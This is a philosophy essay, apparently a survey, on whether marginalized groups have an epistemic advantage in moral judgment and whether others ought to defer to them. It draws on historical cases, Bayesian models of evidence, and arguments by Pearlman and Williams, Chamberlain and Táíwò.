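Enslaved and formerly enslaved people contributed to the campaign against slavery. In 1783 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown more than 130 Africans overboard. The ship's owners were claiming insurance on the victims as lost cargo. Equiano's news gave Sharp an example of what treating people as property meant in practice.

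Enslaved people also contradicted the claim that they were content, which was important to the defence of slavery. Mary Prince, who had been enslaved in Bermuda, Antigua and elsewhere, published her life story in London in 1831. In it she said that "all slaves want to be free" and that she was annoyed by English people who claimed otherwise. White abolitionists wrote down and edited her book, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt it. The rising in Jamaica that began the same December is harder to reconcile with the claim that enslaved people were content. It began largely as a strike for wages, and tens of thousands of enslaved people risked their lives by taking part. The authorities executed hundreds. Many historians think the rising hastened the Abolition Act, which Parliament passed in 1833.

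This is strong evidence for a version of the narrow claim. Enslaved people knew what slavery was like and how badly they wanted to be free, while those who profited from slavery were wrong about this or pretended to be. It is less clear that enslaved people had a better grasp of the moral principle. A planter also knew that he wouldn't want to be a slave, but he failed to give the same wish its proper weight in someone else.

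And people who wanted freedom for themselves did not always oppose slavery for others. The Maroons of Jamaica, who had escaped slavery or descended from people who had, agreed in treaties with the British in 1739 and 1740 to return future runaways. They had fought for years and may have seen no other way to keep their own freedom, so the treaties do not prove that they thought slavery was right. But anyone who treats the rebels' actions as evidence of their beliefs has to treat the Maroons' actions the same way.

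Anderson borrows John Stuart Mill's idea of an experiment in living, in which people test a moral idea by trying to live by it. Emancipation was such an experiment, and whether it seemed to succeed depended on who was judging. Many freed people in Jamaica left the plantations when they could and farmed small plots of their own. Sugar production fell, and critics in Britain called emancipation a failure by that standard, which the freed people had not accepted.

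### Women who campaigned against the vote

Members of a subordinated group have also organized to defend their own subordination. In 1889, 104 British women signed *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage*. The novelist Mary Ward, who helped organize it, became a leader of the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League, founded in 1908. Anti-suffrage women argued that men and women had different spheres, and that women could do more good in local work and charity by staying out of party politics.

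These women had certainly thought about their position and compared their experiences with those of others. They can't all have been as isolated as Radha. A standpoint theorist can point out that many of the leaders were rich or well connected, so they lost little by being unable to vote. Beatrice Potter, a signatory who later became the social reformer Beatrice Webb, supports this reading. She publicly changed her mind in 1906, and later explained that she had opposed the vote because she had never suffered personally from being a woman.

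But theorists should be careful about blaming wealth, because many leading suffragists were also rich and well connected. If wealth explains why one woman was wrong about suffrage, and being a woman explains why another who was just as wealthy was right, the theory can fit any result.

It is also hard to find out what most women thought. In 1895 Massachusetts let women take part in a non-binding referendum on whether they should be able to vote in local elections. About 96 percent of the women who voted were in favour, but only around 23,000 voted, fewer than one in twenty of those eligible. Anti-suffragists had urged women to stay at home, and claimed those who did as supporters. Some doubtless were, but others may not have heard about the vote, or may have had husbands who would have been angry. Massachusetts women look almost unanimous for suffrage if we count only votes, but overwhelmingly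 opposed or indifferent if we count abstentions.

### Choosing cases after the result is known

The claim that oppressed people see moral truths first brings to mind abolition and the suffrage movement, partly because the oppressed people in them won. Other cases, such as the Workingmen's Party of California, get less attention. In the 1870s the party attracted many poor white labourers, including Irish immigrants who had faced contempt themselves. Its slogan was "The Chinese must go!", and in 1882 Congress barred Chinese labourers from the country. The party's labourers knew more about low wages than most politicians did, but they were badly wrong to blame Chinese workers for them.

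Selective memory can make an ordinary record look impressive. Suppose a marginalized group took a side in 40 moral disputes and was right in 20 of them, no better than a coin toss. If later writers remember 18 of the successes but only three of the failures, the group will seem to have been right 18 times out of 21, or 86 percent of the time. The same can happen to elites, whose admirers remember the judge who freed a slave and forget his colleagues who sent runaways back.

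The outcome also affects what we count as the right answer. We grew up in countries where women vote, and would probably think better of Mary Ward if her side had won. With Anderson's approach, we look at whether a change of mind corrected a bias, and not only at which side won. This helps somewhat, but we can also be biased in deciding which biases matter.

Old petitions would allow a fairer test. Legislatures have kept large collections of them, many from people who could not vote, including women, labourers and enslaved people. A historian could take every petition these groups sent to one legislature in a given decade, whatever its outcome, and collect voters' demands on the same subjects. People with different politics could then rate the demands without knowing who had made them. The raters would still judge by today's moral opinions, but forgotten demands would count as much as famous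 ones, including any demands to exclude other people.

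## When does leaving out a group's judgment lose moral evidence?

Suppose a historian runs this test and finds that the petitioners were right less often than the voters. Legislators who ignored the petitioners may still have lost moral evidence, because a person can be less reliable than you are and yet catch mistakes that you make.

Leaving out a group's judgments loses moral evidence when four conditions hold:

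1. The judgments track the truth better than chance.
2. They carry information that the included judges lack.
3. The people making the decision can weigh them sensibly.
4. They could change a decision, or at least a credence, meaning how likely someone thinks a claim is.

Being right more often than chance is a low standard. Even someone who is usually wrong gives you evidence if you know she is usually wrong, because you can believe the opposite of what she says. But people seldom know that a whole group is usually wrong.

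Whether a judgment adds information depends on what the others have already heard. Tilton points out that a woman in a philosophy department will probably give a more accurate account of whether it is sexist than a man there. But if the head of department has already talked to every other woman in it, talking to her may add little.

A small change in a credence may matter later even if it doesn't change today's decision. One complaint may not be enough to act on, but an office that forgets it will treat the next complaint as the first.

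### One mother and a panel of doctors

Suppose a hospital's managers have to decide whether staff may go on examining women in labour without asking each time. Before hearing from anyone, they think the probability that the practice is wrong is 0.5. They consult a panel of senior doctors who trained together and nearly always agree, so they treat the panel's view as a single signal. The panel's reliability is 0.8, meaning that it is right 80 percent of the time, whether a practice is wrong or permissible. The panel says this practice is permissible, which lowers the probability that it is wrong to 0.20.

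The hospital then asks a mother who has given birth there. Her reliability is only 0.7, but her errors are independent of the panel's, so she is no more likely to be mistaken when the panel is. She says the practice is wrong. (These figures are invented, and the evidence on who judges better is too thin to supply real ones.)

If the panel approved 100 practices, of which 20 were wrong and 80 permissible, she would object to 14 of the wrong ones and, mistakenly, to 24 of the permissible ones. Since 14 of her 38 objections would be right, her objection raises the probability that a practice is wrong from 20 percent to about 37 percent.

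The panel is still more likely to be right than she is. But suppose that allowing a wrong practice is twice as bad as stopping a permissible one. The hospital should then stop a practice whenever the probability that it is wrong is above 1/3. Her objection raises the probability above that threshold, so it changes the verdict.

Asking her also reduces the hospital's expected loss, if we count a needlessly stopped practice as a loss of 1 and an allowed wrong as a loss of 2. If the hospital follows only the panel, it allows 20 wrongs among the 100 approved practices, for a loss of 40. If it also listens to her, it allows only six wrongs but needlessly stops 24 practices, for a loss of 36. When the panel condemns a practice, her view doesn't change the decision, because the probability that the practice is wrong is still 0.63 even if she disagrees. Averaged over all practices, her advice cuts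 the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.28 per practice.

The gain is small, and it comes from a person who is usually wrong when she disagrees with the panel. If the hospital ignored the panel and did whatever she said, its expected loss would rise to 0.45. So the hospital should ask her without letting her decide alone.

If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5, and her objection alone would not change the decision. But if a second mother agreed with her, and was equally reliable and made errors independently of her, the probability would rise to 0.58, and the hospital should stop the practice.

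### People who make the same mistakes

If both mothers are only repeating what one midwife told them, their testimony counts as one person's and the probability stays at 0.37. In most real cases the overlap is partial. If there is a 50 percent chance that the second mother copied the first, their agreement raises the probability to about 0.43.

Shared errors among the doctors matter more. Suppose the panel has ten members, and the hospital wrongly treats them as ten independent judges, each with a reliability of 0.8. When all ten approve a practice, the hospital will put the probability that the practice is wrong at less than one in a million. Sixteen independent mothers would then have to object, with none disagreeing, before the hospital changed its mind. An institution that overcounts its own members' judgments can therefore exclude outsiders' evidence even if it listens to all of them.

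The same arithmetic creates a difficulty for standpoint theorists. Twenty women who worked out their view together in a consciousness-raising group may each deserve more trust than a woman who has never discussed the subject. But they share whatever errors remain, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty women who reached the same view separately.

The hospital also has to judge the mother's reliability correctly. If it thinks she is right 90 percent of the time, it will always follow her, with the expected loss of 0.45, which is worse than never asking. In this example, her objection can change the hospital's decision only if it thinks she is right more than two times in three, so if it puts the figure at 60 percent, it will never act on what she says. A manager who underrates mothers out of prejudice may therefore invite them to speak and still make no use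 of what they tell him.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility, and raises it if there is some chance that the evidence will change her decision for the better. A Bayesian is someone who assigns probabilities to claims, revises them in the standard way on learning something new, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

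The proof compares deciding after the evidence with deciding before it. Let *a* stand for the available acts, *s* for the possible states of the world and *e* for the possible results of asking. Then:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s)

If the hospital waits for the answer, it can pick the best act for each possible answer, whereas otherwise it has to pick one act for all of them. Since it could still choose that same act after every answer, waiting can't make it worse off. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to American tax policy. If each state has the tax regime that raises its residents' total income most, national income will be at least as high as under any single regime for the whole country.

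The theorem is about expectations, so a particular piece of evidence can still mislead. Those expectations are based on the person's own probabilities, so the theorem doesn't protect against misjudging a witness. The hospital that overrates the mother as a witness wrongly expects to gain by asking her.

*The Value of Knowledge*, by Skyrms, spells out the proof's other assumptions. One is that gathering the evidence doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is. The proof also assumes that the person knows she will revise her beliefs properly and then act on them.

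Both assumptions can fail when an institution asks marginalized people for their views. If a university asks a secretary about her boss while he is in the room, he may punish her for answering. The university loses nothing by getting this evidence, even if she is punished, and Good's theorem includes only the losses that the decision-maker cares about.

Ahmed and Salow also offer a stranger counterexample, in which a person looks at a clock with no markings. The hand can point in any of 60 directions, and she can see its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on an even number and loses. She would bet wrongly wherever the hand was, so she would do better not to look. The example works only if she can't tell exactly what she has learned, since otherwise she could infer that the hand is in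 the middle of the range. Someone may well get a similarly imprecise impression from another person's story, but there is no general reason to expect such impressions to mislead.

A more relevant difficulty is that nobody can say exactly how reliable a mother's moral judgment is. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem does not generalize to people with imprecise beliefs, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should make decisions.

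### Paying not to know

The theorem also fails for some risk-averse people. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, by Kinney and Bright, bases its model of elite ignorance on this failure.

They imagine a white man called John, who can buy a train ticket for $50 or borrow his roommate's pass. If a conductor examines the pass closely, John must pay a $250 fine. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that conductors favour white passengers. If they do, his chance of a close check is 10 percent, and if they don't, it is 50 percent. His chance of a close check is therefore 42 percent, which makes the expected cost of using the pass $105, so he buys a ticket.

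Now suppose John can find out whether the conductors are biased. If they are, he will use the pass, at an expected cost of $25, and if they aren't, he will buy a ticket. His expected cost falls from $50 to $45, so an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would pay up to $5 for the information.

Kinney and Bright then give John a different attitude to risk, using a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. On this theory, a person starts from the worst possible outcome and adds the improvements he might get, but a risk-averse person gives those improvements less weight than their probabilities. In their example, John squares the probabilities. If he asks about the bias, the worst outcome is a loss of $250. He has a 98 percent chance of doing at least $200 better than that, and an 18 percent chance of saving a further $50 by travelling free. The value of asking is therefore:

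−250 + (0.98² × 200) + (0.18² × 50) = −56.30

Not asking is worth −50 to John, because he then buys a ticket. He would pay up to $6.30 to remain ignorant because of the 2 percent chance that he learns of the bias, relies on it and still gets caught.

This result depends on John's race. Kinney and Bright contrast him with Kelly, a person of color with the same attitude to risk. She would buy a ticket whether or not the conductors favour white people, so finding out whether they do could not lead her to gamble, and she has no reason to avoid learning it. John can stay ignorant without disliking anyone, and he might even be an active anti-racist.

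Kinney and Bright conclude that educating privileged people may achieve less than reducing inequality directly. But they claim only to have found a possible explanation for privileged people's ignorance. It is the actual explanation only if people really do turn down free information because they are averse to risk, and if privileged people overestimate the risks they face. Yong (2024), in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, replies that even within their model, the result depends on how relevant people expect the information to be, what they already think of their options, and how averse to risk they are. Yong thinks the structural conditions that make such ignorance rational are common but can be overcome.

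Suppose the hospital is as risk-averse as John and squares probabilities in the same way. After the panel approves a practice, the hospital should ask the mother, because its risk-weighted loss is 0.63 if it asks her and 0.72 if it doesn't. Asking her cuts the chance of the hospital's worst outcome, allowing a wrong, from 20 percent to 6 percent. John's case differs because information creates a chance of the worst outcome for him.

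But an institution may consider a different outcome the worst. If a university most fears publicly accusing an innocent professor, it can rule that out by never hearing complaints. Risk aversion could then lead it to turn away evidence that would, on average, improve its decisions.

### When ignoring people makes them better informed

The mother in the hospital example had independent information from the start. Jingyi Wu's model in *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (2022; reprinted in her 2023 dissertation, *Those Who Know Better*) shows how a group could gain an advantage just because others ignore it.

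Wu simulated communities of three to 18 people trying to find out which of two options is better. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is better, but for all they know it could be slightly worse. Each person starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. In every round she tries whichever option she favours and updates her confidence based on the results. Suppose B succeeds either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and someone is 70 percent confident that B is better. One success with B raises her confidence to 78 percent. Trying A teaches her nothing, since she already knows its success rate.

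People also learn from one another's results. Members of the marginalized group use everybody's results, while members of the dominant group use only their own group's. Wu took this asymmetry from work on how dominant groups dismiss testimony. One of her illustrations is the housecleaner Blanche.

She ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings. The marginalized group found the truth more often and faster than the dominant group. This is partly to be expected, since its members had more data. But they also found the truth more often than people in a community where everyone listened to everyone and each person had just as much data.

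This happens because people who share all their results can all give up too early on B, the better option. If B has a run of bad luck early on, they all hear about it, switch to A and never learn that they were wrong. A dominant group that ignores outsiders hears about fewer failures, so some of its members keep trying B for longer. The marginalized group sees those members' results and can correct its own mistake. This extra benefit disappears in some very easy problems, which everyone solves within a few rounds.

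The dominant group and the community as a whole both do worse than they would if the dominant group listened to the marginalized group. In some runs the two groups end up permanently divided, with the marginalized group right and the dominant group wrong, even though the dominant group could learn the right answer from the marginalized group.

Wu also modeled people who mostly have contact with their own group. The marginalized group still found the truth more often, even when its members had fewer contacts than the dominant group's, but it could lose its advantage in speed. When the dominant group discounted outsiders' results instead of ignoring them, both groups always ended up with the same belief, though the marginalized group usually reached it sooner.

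These advantages depend on access to the dominant group's evidence. If that group also keeps its own results secret, the two groups are isolated, and the marginalized one may learn less, especially if it is smaller. To have these advantages, its members have to be partly included, like Collins's outsider within.

The model fits practical questions better than moral ones, because everyone in it can see whether an option has succeeded. A hospital could try two ways of examining patients and count the infections after each, but people who disagree about how much a patient's humiliation matters will disagree about which way succeeded. Wu's result supports the claim that ignored people can know more about how things work, but only indirectly supports the claim that they are better judges of what is wrong.

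### Evidence that nobody has put together

Wu's simulated people immediately draw every correct conclusion from their data, so the simulation leaves out the work of achieving a standpoint. In *Privilege and Position* (2020), Catharine Saint-Croix used neighbourhood semantics, a branch of modal logic, to provide tools for describing this work.

In the usual logic of knowledge, anyone who knows two things also knows whatever follows from them together. A neighbourhood model instead gives each person a list of known propositions, which need not include what follows from combining them. It can therefore represent Carmita Wood before the speak-out, when she knew the facts but had not yet combined them into a judgment about harassment at work.

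A hospital that only asks mothers whether a practice is wrong will miss this kind of evidence. If it asked them what happened, somebody else might be able to make the connection. Tools of this kind can show what a person is in a position to know, but not how often people in that position judge correctly, so they can't supply the reliabilities that the hospital needs.

### Does diversity trump ability?

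People often defend including outsiders by citing Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability." The theorem would support the case for variety, which Jeong separates from the case for epistemic advantage.

In Hong and Page's simulations, the possible solutions to a problem are points on a circle, each with a random score. Each solver has a few fixed rules for how far ahead to look, and moves whenever it finds a higher score. When it gets stuck, the next member of its team takes over from that point. Teams of randomly chosen solvers scored higher on average than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tended to use similar rules and so got stuck in the same places.

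The theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Every solver sometimes gets stuck, but whenever the group has not found the best solution, someone in the pool can improve on what it has. If the pool is large enough, the top performers are nearly identical, while a large enough random team is varied enough that whenever the team gets stuck, someone on it can help.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial. The best team amounts to one person who is assumed to fail sometimes, while the random team contains people who are assumed to be able to get past any obstacle. She also found a mistake in the original statement and objected to using the result as mathematical proof that social diversity is beneficial. Later simulations by Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and others suggest that the result depends heavily on solutions being scored at random.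 When nearby solutions have similar scores, so that skill on one problem carries over to another, teams of the best solvers can do better than random teams.

The model is also harder to apply to moral questions because everyone in it agrees on the scores, so when one solver finds a better solution, the others recognize it at once. The officials who judged Wood's reasons for leaving had no such scores. A more varied panel might have thought of more considerations, but its members could still have disagreed about how much each one counted.

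### If there is no objective moral truth

So far, "a reliable judge" has meant someone who tends to get the right answer. Some philosophers deny that moral questions have objectively right answers. Most of them can still make sense of moral evidence, but they have to explain what it is evidence of.

A relativist thinks moral judgments are correct or incorrect by the standards of a person or society. The hospital can still be wrong about its practice by its own standards, perhaps because it doesn't know how frightening the examinations are. The mother's reliability of 0.7 would then be the chance that her verdict matches the one the hospital would reach by those standards if it knew all the relevant facts. But if the hospital's standards give no weight to patients' fear, her objection may not count as evidence. A realist, who believes in objective moral truth, can say such a hospital is missing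 something, while a relativist can say so only from different standards.

Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn hold that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe moral facts. They can still regard some attitudes as ignorant or callous. On their view, the mother's objection is evidence if it gives the hospital a reason to think that a more informed and sensitive person would object too.

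T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives her a more direct role. On his theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. What the practice does to women in labour helps determine whether they could reasonably reject a principle that allows it, so a panel that never hears from them may miss some of the reasons that would make the practice wrong. The panel would still need to assess their objections, because people can reject a principle unreasonably.

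J. L. Mackie's error theory leaves the least room for moral evidence. Mackie thought that people who make moral judgments claim an objective authority that nothing has, so all moral judgments are false. Someone certain of this gives no credence to the claim that the practice is wrong, and nothing the mother says can change that. But he may still want to avoid frightening women in labour, and he may not know that he is frightening them unless he asks.

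## Should others defer to marginalized people's moral judgments?

*Why You Ought to Defer* (Pearlman and Williams 2022) gives the example of a restaurant owner who hangs a sign showing a mermaid or an alien on an all-gender toilet. A nonbinary customer, who identifies as neither a man nor a woman, says that the sign is harmful and should come down, but doesn't explain why.

The owner could treat the objection as evidence, as he would any customer's, and become a little less sure that the sign is harmless. He could give it extra weight, because a nonbinary person has probably seen more of the effects of such signs. Or he could defer, which means believing that the sign is harmful because the customer said so. If he only weighs the objection, even heavily, he may still conclude that the sign is fine.

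### Taking someone's word for it

The philosopher Laurence Thomas gave an early defence of deference in *Moral Deference* (1993), arguing that people owe it to members of groups that society unjustly undervalues. If a Black woman in a white society says she has experienced racism, for example, others should presume she is right. Thomas did not think they could gain the same knowledge by imagining her experience, since "no amount of imagination in the world" gives one person another's experiences and memories. But this presumption can be overturned, and it covers a person's account of her own experiences, not all her moral beliefs.

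Karen Jones defended adopting other people's moral judgments in her 1999 article "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge". Her main example, which Wiland (1999) recounts in a review, is Peter, who lives in a cooperative house that admits new members only by unanimous vote. Women in the house keep rejecting male applicants as sexist. Peter is against sexism but bad at recognizing it, and he thinks it would be irresponsible simply to trust the women. He decides that the rejections are unjust and moves out. Jones thinks he should have taken the women's word.

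Wiland doubts that this would have meant adopting the women's moral judgment. They might only have told Peter a fact, that an applicant treated women differently from men, and he could then have condemned the applicant's behavior on his own principles. Jones (1999) replied that almost all our norms of interaction differ by gender. If she is right, Peter can't condemn every difference in treatment, and needs the women to tell him which ones are wrong.

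Wiland also suggested focusing on moral advice about what to do rather than moral testimony about what to believe. Jones answered that an adviser usually has to know the person well, whereas strangers can give each other testimony. That makes testimony more relevant to a hospital or an employer, which mostly hears from people it doesn't know.

In a passage that Chamberlain quotes, Jones says it is enough that some people have richer experience of certain moral problems. She did not rely on standpoint theory, so a critic who rejects the epistemic advantage thesis could still agree with her about Peter.

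Pearlman and Williams make a stronger claim. They think people have a prima facie duty to defer when someone from a marginalized group that they don't belong to testifies about that marginalized experience. By "prima facie" they mean that the duty is real but other considerations can outweigh it. The owner has good reason to believe the customer if three conditions hold:

1. He justifiably believes that the customer knows more about the matter than he does.
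2. He has no good overriding reason to reject the claim.
3. He should trust the customer on this subject.

On one account of trust, a speaker who sincerely tells a listener something gives an assurance, which resembles a promise. The speaker takes responsibility for the claim's truth, and the listener could rightly feel let down if it were false. A listener who accepts the assurance treats the question as settled and stops looking for confirmation, though new information could still change the listener's mind.

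On their view, the owner also has moral reasons to believe the customer. Refusing would disrespect someone who knows more than he does and add to a long history of ignoring members of that group. But only the customer's greater knowledge makes the claim more likely to be true. The risk of insulting someone is a good reason to listen carefully and check one's own prejudices, though it doesn't seem to be evidence about the sign.

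The first condition may also be too easy to meet. In the sign case, the customer knows the harm, and the owner has little to weigh against it except a joke. But in other cases, such as that of the doctor and his patient in the delivery room, each person knows a harm that the other may underrate. Knowing more about one harm doesn't make either person the better judge of how the two compare.

### Acting on a judgment without believing it

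Pearlman and Williams distinguish epistemic deference, believing a claim because you trust the person who made it, from actional deference, acting in accordance with it. They illustrate the difference with a game in which a player has to disarm a digital bomb. Only his teammates can see the manual, and they have often misread it. With two seconds left, they tell him to press the red button. He should press it even though he has little reason to believe them.

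The reverse can happen too. Someone may sincerely believe an activist who says that people should challenge their relatives' racist remarks, but let one pass at Christmas because his ninety-year-old grandmother made it.

In a more serious example, a friend says that a teacher molested her at school, but she has lied about a related matter before. Pearlman and Williams think that you may lack good enough reason to believe her, but that you should still comfort her and warn her if the film you have picked contains sexual violence. These responses do little harm if she is lying and matter a great deal if she isn't. Getting the teacher dismissed on her word alone is different, because an innocent man might lose his job. Pearlman and Williams allow for this difference by saying that actional deference comes in degrees.

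Much of this follows from ordinary reasoning about risk. The hospital in the earlier example stopped a practice that was probably permissible, because allowing a wrong would have been worse than stopping something permissible. Pearlman and Williams prefer to treat belief as all or nothing, so they need a separate kind of deference to explain such choices. Their account does add that ignoring a friend's advice signals to her that you didn't take her seriously, which reasoning about risk leaves out.

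### A prisoner's complaint about eggs

In 2022 Chamberlain and a colleague taught a ten-week philosophy course in a men's prison in south-east England. A prisoner, whom he calls Nick, told him it was a real injustice that the men had been given no boiled eggs for years. Chamberlain believed him, though he could not fully explain what was unjust about it and doubted the staff meant any harm. He thought going without a cheap, common food might be humiliating for someone already living with many larger deprivations, and that he was badly placed to judge how humiliating.

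Many people would accept this in conversation but expect a philosopher writing about prisons to test Nick's judgment like any other claim. Chamberlain argues that philosophers should defer too, because their discipline's usual questions and theories may not fit Nick's life. Unlike Pearlman and Williams, he also doubts that marginalized people can generally give reasons for their judgments. A philosopher who had insisted that women give an argument before they had the concept of sexual harassment would have learned nothing from them.

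To show that everyone sometimes struggles to give reasons, Chamberlain cites experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about offensive but harmless acts. Many condemned the acts, couldn't say why, and refused to change their minds. But the experiments could equally suggest that these people had no good reason for their judgment and were simply disgusted. Chamberlain is right that people can have good reasons they can't express, but an outsider can't tell whether they have such reasons from their failure to express them.

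Chamberlain also has to explain why the duty is owed to marginalized people in particular. The philosopher David Borman thinks we should defer to anyone whose experience differs from ours, because everyone is the best judge of their own interests. Chamberlain replies that the harms marginalized people suffer make one another worse, in ways that outsiders can't easily see. His example is men who complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs. The men know what it is like to lose out, but Chamberlain would trust the women, who know what it is like to get such jobs after a long history of exclusion. This is a good reason to trust women about the general pattern, but a weaker reason to trust them about whether a particular firm treated a particular man fairly, since he may have seen the relevant documents.

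Chamberlain asks fairly little of philosophers. They should "start from a position of trust" and then examine everyone's beliefs, including the marginalized group's, in long-term projects with its members. They may find that the supposed injustice doesn't exist. He also wants them to withhold trust where they see signs of malice or prejudice, for instance if Peter's housemates accused only non-white men of sexism. The restaurant owner, by contrast, uses deference to end the inquiry.

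### Knowing without understanding

Many philosophers find something odd about taking moral judgments on trust, whoever makes them. We believe a chemist about chemistry, but a person who thought eating meat was wrong only because someone else said so would seem to be missing something.

The philosopher Alison Hills says that Peter lacks moral understanding. On her account, as Chamberlain describes it, a person who understands why something is wrong can explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. Hills thinks this matters because an action has moral worth only if someone does it for the right reasons. *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes* (2025) argues that taking a moral claim wholly on trust also puts a person in a bad position to form attitudes, such as indignation, that have moral worth. Peter, for example, might be indignant at an applicant only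 because his housemates are.

Pearlman and Williams reply that an outsider can't fully understand a wrong that depends on experiences he hasn't had, so his lack of full understanding can't be an objection to his deferring. They add that he usually understands part of the wrong. The owner, for example, knows who is objecting and can guess that the sign has to do with how people treat nonbinary customers. He can read more about it afterwards if he wants to.

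This reply works best if outsiders can't learn. If Dror is right that oppressed people's advantage is almost entirely contingent, the owner could come to understand the problem, and the question is why he doesn't. He often has a decent reason, such as being busy running the restaurant.

Another reply is that, whatever outsiders can learn, knowledge without understanding is better than neither, which even Hills accepts. Peter would also be more likely to find out what was wrong with the applicants if he began by accepting that something was. Erich Matthew Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues that if ordinary testimony can justify a belief, it is no more problematic for moral testimony to do so.

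So the worry about understanding shows that someone who defers gets less than he might have, which is more serious if he defers all the time. It doesn't show that deferring is wrong.

### The people who get asked

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who is Black, describes a call from Helen, a freelance journalist. She had given up a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black, and she offered it to him. The kind offer worried him because Helen was thinking of people in poor, segregated neighbourhoods, and he hadn't grown up in one either. American immigration law had favoured skilled workers like his parents, whose money and education helped him into advanced classes and eventually a university post. If he had grown up in one of those neighbourhoods, he says, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been having the conversation.

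He thinks deference therefore tends to produce elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. These members are part of the discussion because of the ways they differ from the rest of the group. Deferring to them may even make things worse, since the other participants may feel that they have heard from the group and stop wondering who is missing.

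Pearlman and Williams could say that Helen misapplied their rule, which covers testimony about a person's own experience. They also think people should seek out members of a group who are marginalized in different ways. But they admit that their account doesn't address how people come to be included in the conversation. Táíwò is mainly criticizing what people do in practice, and it is much easier to email a professor than to interview people in a prison or a refugee camp.

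Táíwò also thinks people who defer expect too much of trauma. He has feared for his life and dignity, and he very seldom looks back on those moments and thinks, "That was educational." Suffering can teach people, but he would bet that it more often damages them. Expecting traumatized people to supply the answers also leaves them with work that everyone should share. Pearlman and Williams reply that trauma alone isn't enough reason to disbelieve someone, or we would have to doubt most refugees. That seems right, but it doesn't address the objection that deference leaves too much of the work to traumatized people.

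Táíwò's alternative is to build institutions in which people can find things out together. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed discoloured, bad-smelling tap water soon after the city changed its supply in 2014, but state officials insisted that it was safe. The residents recruited scientists with laboratories, handed out sample kits to neighbours and proved the officials wrong about the lead. They didn't need anyone to defer to them about how it felt to be poisoned. However, Flint was an easier case than most moral disputes, because a laboratory can measure lead but can't determine whether Nick's missing eggs were an injustice.

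### What deferring does to the person who defers

Tilton and Toole are more concerned about what happens to people who make a habit of deferring. José Medina links privileged people's arrogance with their laziness about finding things out. Tilton and Toole argue that people who think they could never know something have as little reason to ask about it as people who think they already know it.

Suppose the owner takes down his sign without understanding the objection. If an employee asks why, he can only say that a customer told him to, and he will probably miss a similar insult in next month's advertisement. Tilton and Toole think his inability to explain the objection makes him a worse ally, because other people might have listened to him. They describe Grandfathers for Yes, an Irish group of older men who campaigned to end the country's abortion ban and presented their position as sensible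 and compassionate. The campaign would have lost these advocates if they had stayed out of the debate because they weren't women.

On subjects to which marginalization is relevant, Tilton and Toole want people to include marginalized people in the inquiry and give their testimony special weight. They think a listener surprised by a claim should ask why the speaker believes it, even if the claim goes against progressive opinion, since dismissing every such claim as false consciousness would protect that opinion from fair criticism.

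Their case against habitual deference is plausible, but they offer no evidence that deferring stunts people's skills, and it doesn't have to. Apprentices learn a trade by deferring to their teachers for years. Pearlman and Williams also allow the owner to go on learning, provided he isn't trying to undermine the customer.

Tilton and Toole accept that we should defer to climate scientists because we lack the time to learn what they know, even though we could learn it in principle. By the same reasoning, a busy business owner could sometimes defer to a nonbinary customer. Their argument against deference is much stronger when applied to someone who works on the subject every day and has years to learn.

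### Deciding whom to ask

One can think that marginalized people have an epistemic advantage and leave open whether anyone should adopt their conclusions. Cardiff University's blog post on "zetetic" standpoint epistemology (from a Greek verb for seeking) divides inquiry into stages: choosing a question, investigating it and eventually closing it. The post concentrates on the investigation, and on how an inquirer should choose where to get her evidence.

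Suppose someone wants to know whether a remark was a microaggression, a small slight that expresses prejudice, and knows only that one possible informant belongs to an oppressed group and the other to a dominant group. She should ask the oppressed person, because oppressed people usually have an advantage in judging such questions. But group membership is only a rough guide to who has this advantage. If she learns that one member of a racial minority has suffered discrimination and another hasn't, she should ask the one who has. She should use information about people's experiences, incentives and contacts whenever she has it, and rely on group membership when she doesn't.

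Helen, following this method, would have looked for someone who had grown up in the kind of neighbourhood she was writing about. The inquirer can still reject what she hears. The post says the method "falls short of justifying complete deference", although moral reasons might still support something closer to it.

Sometimes she will also have to ask members of the dominant group. In the post's comments, one of its writers mentions wrongs that consist in treating one group worse than another, which a person may not be able to see from her own experience. For example, a woman can't tell from her own payslip that the men in her office earn more.

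However, asking people for evidence puts a burden on them that deferring avoids. The nonbinary customer may be tired of explaining toilet signs to strangers, and an owner who won't act until he has heard all the reasons is asking for free labour. He can reduce the burden by reading what people have already written, or by paying someone for their time.

### When members of a group disagree

Borman lists Native Americans among the people best placed to say whether "Redskins", the former name of Washington's American football team, was offensive. But Native Americans disagreed about the name. The National Congress of American Indians had campaigned against it for decades. In a 2016 Washington Post poll, nine in ten Native American respondents said it didn't bother them. In a 2020 study led by the psychologist Stephanie Fryberg, about half said it offended them, and objections were more common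 among those who often took part in tribal cultural practices.

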